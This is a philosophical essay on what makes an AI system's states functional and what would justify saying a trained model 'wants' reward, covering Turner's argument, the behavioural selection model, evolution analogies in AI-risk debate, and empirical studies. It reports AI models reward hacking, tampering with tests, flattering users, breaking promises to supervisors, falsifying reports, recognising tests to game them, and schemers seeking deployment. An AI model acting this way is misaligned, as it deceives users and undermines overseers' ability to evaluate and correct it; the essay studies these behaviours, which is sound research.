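An AI system's functions could instead come from the purposes people have for it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, defends this view against accounts that base functions on training history. It proposes that a system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. On this account, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. The function of a part is whatever it does that contributes to the purpose of the whole system.

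The philosopher C. Hurshman argued in 2024 that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network, because the engineers don't know what those parts do. The conference paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. The minerals had the function of forming the plates because the plates served that purpose.

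The strongest argument for deployment functions is that researchers who examine a network's internal states usually want to explain why it succeeds or fails at its present task. That task may differ from what its training rewarded.

The account has two problems. First, it explains the content of a network's states by people's intentions, which already have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of how meaning first arises can't do this without being circular. The objection matters less if the theory is only about artefacts, but a network's states would then have meaning only in the way that the marks on a map do. Second, if a part's function is what it contributes, a part that has never contributed anything has no function and so can't malfunction. The paper's phrase "characteristic contribution" allows for occasional failures, but the account then needs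 some way to determine what is characteristic.

### A chatbot that flatters its user

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on approval ratings and sells it as a source of accurate answers. Users with no opinion on a question approved of 80% of accurate replies and 60% of inaccurate ones. Those with a mistaken opinion approved of 90% of replies that agreed with them and 50% of replies that corrected them. A customer writes that she is sure antibiotics will cure her cold, and the chatbot tells her she is right.

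The chatbot's reply about antibiotics is false, but every part of the network may have done what training favoured it for. Training favoured parts that detect a user's opinion and steer the reply towards it, because they raised approval, and those parts did so here. The network may also contain parts that carry correct information about antibiotics, since accuracy earned approval when users had no opinion. Those parts may be working too, without influencing this reply. On Butlin's account, the chatbot's goal, if it has one, is approval, and flattery serves it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could call the reply a failure only to the extent that truth itself affected which internal states training preserved.

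The chatbot has failed by the standard of the company's advertising. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on whether a language model's sentences have meaning, supports this verdict, since it holds that designers give such a model the function of producing true and relevant sentences. But deployment functions can conflict. The customer may be using the chatbot for reassurance, and the company may care more about keeping subscribers than about accuracy. The reply then fulfils two deployment functions and fails a third, and the definition includes no rule for whose purpose takes priority.

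Suppose that a software fault reverses the signal from the parts that detect opinions. The chatbot misreads the customer as doubting that antibiotics cure colds, agrees with that supposed doubt, and so gives her the right answer. By the standard of training it is malfunctioning, although it has done what the company promised.

Neither standard is the only correct one, so anyone who says the chatbot is malfunctioning should specify which standard they are using. The customer is entitled to use the company's standard. An engineer who wants to fix the problem also needs to know about the training, because a search for a damaged part would find nothing. Similarly, if someone sells a friendly retriever as a guard dog and it welcomes a burglar, the dog's nose and ears still work. To get a different chatbot, the company would have to change what it rewards in training.

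### From malfunction to wanting

If training did shape the chatbot in this way, we can say that some of its parts are for winning approval and that they malfunction when they misread a user's opinion. It doesn't follow that the chatbot wants approval. It would want approval only if training had produced a state that represents approval as an outcome and guides the choice of replies towards it. A disposition to agree with people could have earned the same ratings without any such state.

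Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction. They think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for those dispositions suggestive in games but inconclusive overall. They were writing in 2024, about models much less capable than today's.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues more confidently that "language agents" can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories. These programs use a language model to plan, and they store their beliefs, plans and goals as English sentences. The argument relies on what a system stores and how that guides its behaviour now, which is the right kind of evidence for a claim about wanting. By that standard, a language agent could want something its training never rewarded, if someone wrote it into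 the list of goals.

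## Whether a trained model wants what its training rewarded

A chatbot trained on approval ratings might want approval, or it might only have habits that earned it during training. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that the systems reinforcement learning produces generally don't try to get as much reward as they can, although textbooks often describe the system in training that way.

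### Turner's argument

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. The definition is about choices, so a system could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action. Those computations were probably about trash, such as recognizing it and picking it up. Turner asks why the robot would press the button itself if it later learned what the button does. It could predict that pressing the button would make it press more often in future, but its training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of the button. A robot that cared about putting trash away would have a reason to avoid the button,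 since pressing it might make the robot care about something else.

Turner thinks the word "reward" obscures this because it suggests something the recipient enjoys. He proposes "cognition-updater" as a more accurate name, and few people would assume that a robot wants its cognition updated.

He leaves open the possibility that reward could become a goal. If a system already chooses an action because it expects reward, and reward follows, training strengthens that way of choosing. The effect of a reward depends on which computations are present when it arrives.

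Some algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that the proofs assume much more exploration than real training allows, since a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

Turner also considers the argument that training selects for systems that get reward, so it should produce systems that seek it. He replies that, by the same reasoning, people should seek genetic fitness. He then imagines a system that gets reward only for reaching a goal, which is also the only red object around. In his view, training then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In Sober's terms, though, there was selection for reaching the goal and only selection of movement towards red things, because reaching the goal would still bring reward if someone repainted it. Turner's conclusion still holds. A network that steers by colour and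 one that recognizes the goal in some other way earn identical rewards, so knowing what training selected for doesn't tell us which network we have.

### Planning for reward and thinking about graders

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. Critics reply that even these methods can produce a network that itself pursues reward.

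Suppose a network must choose between two levers, one of which gives 1 point while the other gives nothing. If the left lever always gives the point during training, the network learns to pull left, and it will keep pulling left after someone swaps the levers. Now suppose a coin toss before each round of 20 pulls decides which lever gives points, and the network's input includes the results of its earlier pulls. Always pulling left earns an average of 10 points per round. Repeating a pull that earned a point and switching after one that didn't earns 20 or 19 points, an average of 19.5, so training favours that strategy. Once the network has learned it, it will find the lever that gives points in every new round, even if engineers freeze its parameters.

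This network follows reward in a way that the first one doesn't, though a rule as simple as "repeat or switch" hardly amounts to wanting. In richer tasks, the same pressure can favour networks that predict which action will be rewarded and choose accordingly. A trained network may therefore plan for reward even though its training algorithm doesn't, and ruling this out because the algorithm doesn't plan would again confuse the process with its product.

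Language models raise a further difficulty for Turner. Before reinforcement learning, they are pretrained on a large amount of text, some of it about tests, graders and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore produce the thought "the grader will run these tests" as soon as reinforcement learning begins, and if that thought leads to a high-scoring answer, training will strengthen it. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed how pretraining changes the starting point. In 2025 he accepted that he had missed this possibility and that training on human feedback might well reinforce such thoughts.

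Training on a wider range of tasks may also make a model more likely to adopt reward as a goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* acknowledged that thinking about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, while knowledge of mazes helps only with mazes. Turner's main point still stands, that reward doesn't become a goal merely because it is reward. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has become one in a given model.

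### Four products of one reward history

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs and gives it a reward of 1 whenever a program passes the tests. If every program that passes also does what the user asked, at least four kinds of model could earn the same rewards. They would differ in new situations:

| What training produced | If a test contains an error | If the model learns that graders now favour short programs, while the user wants a detailed one |
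|---|---|---|
| A model that pursues the intended task | Writes the correct program and fails the test | Writes a detailed program |
| A model that pursues a correlate, passing tests | Writes a wrong program that passes | Has no reason to change |
| A model that pursues the grader's approval | Writes a wrong program that passes | Writes a short program |
| A bundle of habits tied to particular contexts | Depends on which habit the situation triggers | Probably doesn't change |

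The third row covers several possibilities, because approval and reward can also differ. If a bug let a model overwrite the reward number that the training program uses, a model that wanted reward would exploit the bug even if the grader disapproved. Real models may also be mixtures. One model might behave as the first row describes in conversation and as the third describes when it writes code.

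A classic 2022 experiment showed that training can produce an agent that pursues something other than what was rewarded. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. This small network had not been trained on text about graders, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a modern language model would pursue graders' approval.

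### The behavioural selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the behavioural selection model as a way to compare such candidates. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates the central question as which "cognitive patterns" (computations inside a network that drive its behaviour) lead to actions in training that most help those same patterns survive into deployment, when people use the trained network for real work. This is close to the gene's-eye view. A pattern, like a gene, can spread its influence without wanting to.

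The post describes three kinds of pattern that would do well:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at having influence in deployment, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at something else in the long term and seek influence in deployment as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that together score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users.

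In their ideal forms, fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges behave alike in training, so we can't predict from the rewards which one training will produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares them on simplicity instead. Training strengthens a single, widely applicable goal on every task, but strengthens each part of a kludge only where that part is useful. This favours fitness-seekers and schemers. But a schemer also has to reason that it should seek reward only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If the model never uses that reasoning in training, it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

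However, the advantage of simplicity may be small. "Do whatever scores well" is a short goal, but a model with this goal must still work out what scores well in thousands of situations, and that may require nearly as much knowledge as the kludge stores in its habits.

Fitness-seekers can also differ among themselves. In many versions of reinforcement learning, an action at step t is reinforced in proportion to its return,

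Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an action that brings 5 points now has a return of 5, while one that brings 6 points two steps later has a return of only 4.86. A model that wanted the highest total reward for the episode would wait for the 6 points, and a model that wanted the highest return on its current action would take the 5. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. In that case, Redwood Research points out, the two aims recommend the same actions, and training could produce either.

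Other models might care about what happens after the episode ends. The post *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes on-episode reward-seekers as the most likely result of reinforcement learning. But it adds that what a model learned before reinforcement learning could favour longer-term aims, which might survive if the pressure against them is weak.

A model that pursues the intended task scores well only if the rewards are accurate. For example, if honest programs pass 90% of the tests and cheating programs pass all of them, training favours cheating wherever the two differ.

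The behavioural selection model also leaves out what happens when a trained model reflects on its own motives. The follow-up post concedes that this gap is important, since such reflection might turn out to be the main cause of those motives. The selection model also leaves out how a pattern first arises, so a pattern that would score well may never appear. It is therefore more useful for generating hypotheses than for forecasting. Researchers can use it to work out which motives to look for and why good behaviour in training can't distinguish them.

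### What models learn when they learn to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's production training also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated evaluations.

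Outsiders couldn't check this directly without access to Claude or Anthropic's training methods. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models had to solve programming problems in an environment with three deliberate weaknesses, one of which let a program exit early with a code that signals success. In one version, the researchers described the tricks in the instructions and told the models not to use them. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the tricks, then left the tricks out of the instructions.

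All four models learned to cheat under most settings when the instructions included the tricks, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents alone. The effects on other behaviour were much less consistent. Across the Olmo runs that learned to cheat from documents, average misalignment on the evaluations ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one evaluation, which tested whether a model would frame a colleague, with rates of 15% to 65%. The run with the highest average was not clearly worse than its control, because the control, which had the same training without the chance to cheat, had also drifted towards misalignment. Given both the documents and the instructions, the largest model learned to cheat and became significantly *less* misaligned.

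These results support Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat can change a model's wider behaviour, but suggest the change depends heavily on the model and the details of training. They are also poor evidence that the models wanted reward. A model that frames a colleague in an unrelated test doesn't obviously expect any reward for it. It may instead have learned from its own cheating to act like a bad character in general.

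### The same answers with different instructions

Experiments on "inoculation prompting" fit that explanation. The technique is to ask for the bad behaviour during training and leave out the request when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. Copies trained with ordinary instructions learned to cheat. Others were trained on the same solutions with an added instruction to cheat, such as a request for code that passes the visible test and fails on anything else. These copies cheated less afterwards under normal instructions, and with two of the four instructions tried, they wrote correct programs more often than the original model. Irrelevant instructions, such as a request not to use the programming language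 C#, worked much worse.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They trained it on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training instructions said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also used training data known to make models broadly malicious, such as examples of insecure code. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to that data greatly reduced the malice the models showed later, when the line was absent.

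Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This could happen because, when a model chooses between two answers, gradient descent on the usual loss shifts the log-odds of the trained answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the shift towards cheating is about a tenth as large.

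Inoculation is not fully reliable. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong maths answers. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct was far less effective. Tan and colleagues found that instructions such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in models they had inoculated.

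Both teams had models imitate fixed answers, so neither showed what happens when developers keep a *reward* the same and change the instructions. The evidence on that is weaker. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the technique has given only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and cites work that attributes part of the technique's effect to using any fixed instruction during training. Golechha and colleagues trained one model six times with reinforcement learning, varying the instructions about cheating. The model learned to cheat every time, soonest when the instructions asked it to. Anthropic had reported that inoculation helped, but in this study the most misaligned results on two evaluations came from runs with inoculating instructions. This could be chance, since each instruction had one run.

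The imitation experiments still show that the target behaviour alone does not determine what a model learns. How the instructions present that behaviour can also change the resulting model, so an account that covers only what training encouraged is incomplete.

### Models that side with the grader

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a grader's approval comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs and observing what the model did.

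They made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy read that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the models had no examples of behaviour to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed for its task. The researchers tested an early and a late version from the same training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. These are the shares of trials in which each copy broke its promise:

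| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second evaluation, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

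The documents put the grader's preferences in conflict with another party's. Otherwise, a model that learns that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. In early trials without this conflict, the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please, even when they had trained it to please a particular party.

They also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 sided more often with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When neither party was the grader, o3's preference between the two changed comparatively little, so the model probably hadn't just become more responsive to instructions from anyone.

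Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, style shifted towards whatever the grader preferred by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. Both had learned to cheat, but their style shifted by very different amounts, so cheating alone is an unreliable sign that a model wants approval.

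The o3 results come from a single training run, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was also weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a model might show no effect only because it hadn't absorbed the documents.

Evidence from newer models points the same way but is less direct. Højmark and colleagues summarize findings that Anthropic published about its own models in 2026. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When researchers suppressed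 its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. That seems fair, since the evidence shows a growing tendency in some models and settings rather than a single goal that governs everything they do.

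### What would justify "the model wants X"

High reward in training is weak evidence that a model wants reward, because all four products in the coding example earn it. We learn more about whether a model wants X by testing it where X occurs without the things that usually accompany it. Moving the coin in CoinRun separates reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end of the level, but it would take another test to separate reaching the coin from reaching a round yellow object. The case that a model wants X gets stronger as such tests rule out more alternatives.

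If a model wants X, it should also change its methods when its beliefs about how to get X change, without further training. A rat that still presses a lever for food it no longer likes is acting from habit. Similarly, a coding model that keeps tampering with tests after learning that they no longer affect its score is probably doing so from habit. A model that instead switches to whatever the grader now rewards is behaving as if it wanted approval.

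Internal evidence can strengthen the case that a model wants X if researchers show that its representation of X helps guide its choice of actions. Finding the representation isn't enough, since a model can represent a grader and ignore its preferences. The result from Claude Fable 5 is some evidence that the representation guides actions, but rewards might also have fallen because the intervention made the model worse at its tasks. The evidence would be stronger if editing the representation so that the grader appeared to favour a different outcome made the model pursue that outcome competently.

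By these standards, it is reasonable to say that the late version of o3 wanted the grader's approval on some coding tasks. Its beliefs about the grader changed its choices, sometimes against its developers' wishes, and it sometimes cited approval as a reason in its written reasoning. Wanting in this sense means representing an outcome and acting to bring it about, and doesn't imply that the model felt anything. The evidence doesn't support the same claim about every model trained with reward, or even about o3 in every setting.

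A capable model may recognize such a test and invalidate it. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that had to choose between users' preferences and a grader's. It chose the users' because it thought the real graders would reward that. Someone who saw only the choice would have thought the model was loyal to users. Partly for this reason, the researchers taught models about graders through training documents instead of in the prompt.

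It is also hard to tell whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer that seeks reward so its developers will deploy it would pass most tests for wanting reward. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A model that cared only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers would then refuse to deploy it. A schemer should decline, because it needs to be deployed. However, a model that simply wants to do its job should also decline, and a reward-seeker might decline if it suspected the developers were lying.

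## Evolution as evidence in arguments about AI risk

Before researchers could run such tests on capable models, many of them argued from human beings, the one case of highly intelligent products that already existed. The usual argument runs:

1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans nonetheless came to want other things, and many use contraception.
3. Training optimizes an AI system for what its developers reward.
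4. So the system may come to want things its developers did not intend.

Some people use this argument to show that such a thing could happen, and others to show that it almost certainly will. The human case supports the first claim much better than the second.

### An analogy with a warning attached

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's "purpose", what it was optimized to do, from its "goal", what it optimizes for, if anything. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

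Training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is what the training algorithm uses to score networks, and the mesa-objective is what the network uses to choose its outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective.

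"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives an example close to Turner's red goal. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red, and it may end up seeking red things instead. *Inner alignment* is the problem of getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective, and *outer alignment* is the problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers want.

Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration from another field. Plants carry out heuristics that selection favoured, but human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which is how people came to build computers and decide against having children. In a footnote, they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also wanted to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", partly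 because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and sounded anthropomorphic.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses natural selection as an example of an optimizer, but its definition requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, and natural selection doesn't represent an objective anywhere. This barely weakens the paper's main arguments, which are about trained networks.

### Squirrels that do not plan for spring

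The comparison plays a larger role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. One step in the argument is that training produces minds that pursue strange things, and human evolution is the best-known illustration of that claim.

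*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the step with squirrels. A squirrel could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter, mate in spring and pass on its genes. It would need to understand winter, food and mating, but its ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel could understand all that. Mutation was far more likely to produce an instinct to hide nuts. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect gradient descent to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at the time, such as an impulse to flatter users. They guess that a superintelligence would pass through a stage with many such shallow drives and end up with a mixture of goals that nobody chose.

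### The premises without goal words

All four steps of the usual argument can be put in causal terms:

| Usual wording | Causal wording |
|---|---|
| Evolution optimized humans for fitness | Heritable variants tended to become more common if they led carriers and their relatives to leave more descendants |
| Humans came to want other things | Human brains represent and pursue outcomes such as sweet food and company, and seldom the number of their gene copies |
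| Training optimizes an AI system for what its developers reward | Updates make outputs like those that scored well in training more probable |
| The system may want things its developers did not intend | The network may represent and pursue outcomes other than high scores, or other than what its developers had in mind |

The restated premises still show that a long history of selection produced capable minds that mostly don't pursue what made their ancestors' genes common. Selection for an effect therefore doesn't determine the motives of what it produces, and nothing in the description of training implies that training must determine them.

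The word "nonetheless" is misleading because it implies that humans frustrated an aim. Yudkowsky and Soares put quotation marks around "wanted" and "tried" when they write about natural selection, but they also write "Unfortunately for Nature" and urge readers not to repeat "the error of evolution". This language matters because it suggests that evolution tried and failed to make creatures that want fitness. Nobody was trying, so the human case contains no failed attempts. If a designer had been trying for three billion years, the failures would be evidence that the task is hard, and AI developers should be very worried.

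The conclusion also covers two gaps, one between training scores and the network's motives and the other between the scores and what developers intend. Human evolution provides a parallel only for the first. Nobody chose fitness as an imperfect measure of what they wanted, so we can't learn from evolution how well developers will choose what to reward.

We also can't infer from the human case how often training gives a model the goal it rewards. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so they would not have had fitness as a goal even if selection usually gave its target to minds that could represent it. A language model, by contrast, has concepts of helpfulness and grading before reinforcement learning begins.

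A defender of the argument can reply that having a concept isn't enough, since many people now understand genetic fitness and still prefer ice cream. Those people, though, learned about fitness after selection had shaped their tastes. A model already has the relevant concepts when training shapes its behavior, so training can strengthen their influence. But it might strengthen the concept of pleasing a grader rather than the concept of helping.

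### Whether humans missed the target

The writer Kaj Sotala objected in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, not what it favours. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and breeds mainly from those that look pale to her. She starts with 100 moths, in which 60% of the copies of a colour gene are the pale version. Each pale copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5, so the pale share rises to 67.5%. These fitness figures measure how strongly she favoured paleness, but it would be strange to say she was breeding for fitness. Sotala thinks the same is true of natural selection, which favoured dark moths when soot blackened English cities and pale ones when the air became cleaner.

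Sober's toy supports him. The toy selects for smallness, and reaching the bottom is a result of being small, so nobody would say that the toy selects for reaching the bottom. Fitness is likewise an expected result of certain properties, not one of those properties.

If Sotala is right, we should compare human motives with the particular traits that selection favoured. Selection favoured caring for children, which most people still do. It also favoured other desires, which competed with the desire for children long before contraception. So humans may be closer to what selection favoured than is usually argued. Sotala takes the human case as weak evidence that an AI system trained to care about human values would continue to care about them as it became more capable.

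His critics replied that selection did not favour moth colours at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because birds overlooked them, so survival and reproduction explain both changes of colour. Critics also pointed out that a man could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating to sperm banks, yet very few men try. Sotala answered that selection never favoured donating because there were no sperm banks in our evolutionary past.

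The two sides agree about how people behave but judge that behaviour by different standards, and either standard can determine the result in advance. If the standard is the number of descendants, nearly everyone falls far short of what is possible. If the standard is acting on drives that selection favoured, almost any behaviour meets it, because some inherited drive contributes to it.

Sotala later distinguished a weak version of the argument, which he accepts, from a strong version, which he rejects. In the weak version, behaviour that once had some effect may stop having it when conditions change. In the strong version, behaviour will depart so far from its original effect that it becomes practically unrecognizable.

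The weak version of the evolution argument is enough to worry a developer. The CoinRun agent was doing what training had reinforced when it ran to the end of the level, but it missed the coin. Old motives can also lead to new actions as abilities grow. People have always feared disease, but that fear only recently helped bring about worldwide vaccination and the end of smallpox. The result was good in this case, but a motive that is harmless in a weak system may cause harm once the system becomes powerful.

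### Why human abilities grew so quickly

Some writers also use evolution to predict how an AI system's abilities will grow. Soares has described a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. The supposed precedent is that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the rapid rise in human capabilities had a cause specific to evolution. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on little besides their genes, and nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Humans can pass on what they learn through culture. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while selection makes one change per generation. Even if only a ten-thousandth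 of what people learn survived them, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

These figures are very rough, since nobody knows how to compare a brain's update with a generation of selection, but the argument depends only on the difference in speed being huge. Developers don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the training method, so Pope thinks AI systems have no comparable reserve to release. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other companies can learn almost nothing about their own cars.

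Newer models may restore a little of this two-level structure, because they work through long chains of reasoning that disappear unless saved. But the difference in speed is much smaller. By this crude count, a model that writes 10,000 words before its answer takes 10,000 steps, compared with Pope's 1.2 billion. Training also acts directly on the reasoning that led to a reward, whereas selection cannot correct a child's learning as the child grows up.

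Pope thinks AI systems could cause a rapid rise in AI abilities by doing AI research or by collecting their own training data. He expects this to be less abrupt than the rise in human abilities, and easier to manage because researchers can already experiment with early versions of both methods.

Pope's second objection, about motives, is to the common habit of describing humans as if evolution had trained them on the savannah and then deployed them in cities. Pope argues that every brain learns afresh from birth, so ancient and modern humans are more like two models trained by the same method on different data. For example, someone who loves diet cola learned to love it by drinking it.

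This is a good objection to using contraception as evidence about how a finished model will behave after its release. It is weaker against the more general claim that selection for an effect need not produce a mind that wants that effect, because that claim is about the result of the whole process, including any learning along the way. CoinRun is better evidence than human history about what happens when a model moves from training to use.

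### Which differences matter

Analogies compare things that differ, so a list of differences doesn't refute one. A difference matters if it changes the mechanism that is supposed to lead to the conclusion. Natural selection is billions of years older than gradient descent, but no conclusion about AI depends on how old natural selection is. Pope's point about culture matters because the predicted jump depends on how knowledge accumulates.

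Some differences between evolution and AI training make the outlook worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that natural selection had to fit the instructions for everything it built into a genome of 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model they discuss, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times as much. Our ancestors did better if they seemed like good friends, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that genes for real friendship were a compact way to achieve this, because a genome has no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can fit enormous numbers of conversational patterns into a model's parameters, so it could produce a model that talks like a friend without being friendly.

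This account of friendship is speculative, but it is the right kind of argument because it identifies a mechanism and explains how changing that mechanism would affect the result. If people owe some of their motives to the genome's small size, though, those motives are a poor guide to which ones gradient descent will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using only specific, narrow biological analogies, and only with care.

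### Developers who do have aims

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book in 2025, said the most basic difference is that developers will be trying to produce systems that behave well in new environments, whereas evolution wasn't trying to produce beings that would maximize fitness in them. Developers can test a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. They can also shape it in fine detail, look for problems inside it and train it not to seek power.

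Because developers have aims, we can still say that a model failed when we describe its training in causal terms. The flattering chatbot failed by its company's standard, so we can call it misaligned without personifying training. It doesn't follow that evolution failed, or that gradient descent has an aim of its own. Developers can also look for a model's faults and correct them, which nobody was doing while humans evolved.

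Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, answered in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book already discusses differences between evolution and machine learning. He says the analogy illustrates a specific point, that the link between a training target and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is complex and contingent by default. He then restates the argument without evolution:

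1. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that balance out at success in training.
2. Current models show many signs of such conflicting drives.
3. Developers' repairs tend to hide problems without removing their causes, as when a model's restraints break down once users switch to Portuguese.

This version of the argument is better because people can check it. The second and third steps are claims about existing models, and developers could counter the third by making repairs that still work in situations very different from those used in training. The first step is harder to test, and without evolution as evidence, it needs support from theory or from experiments on many kinds of models.

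MacAskill replied that none of Bensinger's responses shows that an AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely, and that he puts the risk at 1% to 10%. The three steps don't seem enough to justify the book's near-certainty, which also rests on further premises. One is that some faults will appear only after a system has reflected on itself or built other systems. Human evolution offers little evidence about how often developers would catch such faults in time.

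*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers now have much more direct evidence about how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations, and that even poor direct evidence is better than the analogy to evolution. But it concedes that no competing analogy seems to make the same argument more defensibly. Defenders of the analogy reply that researchers can't realistically test what a model would do if it could take over the world, whereas humans did gain vast new powers. Direct tests are therefore incomplete, but that doesn't make humans a reliable guide to what a model would do with such power.

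### When goal language reassures

Goal language can also make people too confident. "Evolution failed to align us" suggests a designer who failed, and "training gives models what we reward" suggests one who succeeded. Someone who accepts the second phrase may overlook the gap between training scores and the network's motives, and the gap between those scores and what developers want.

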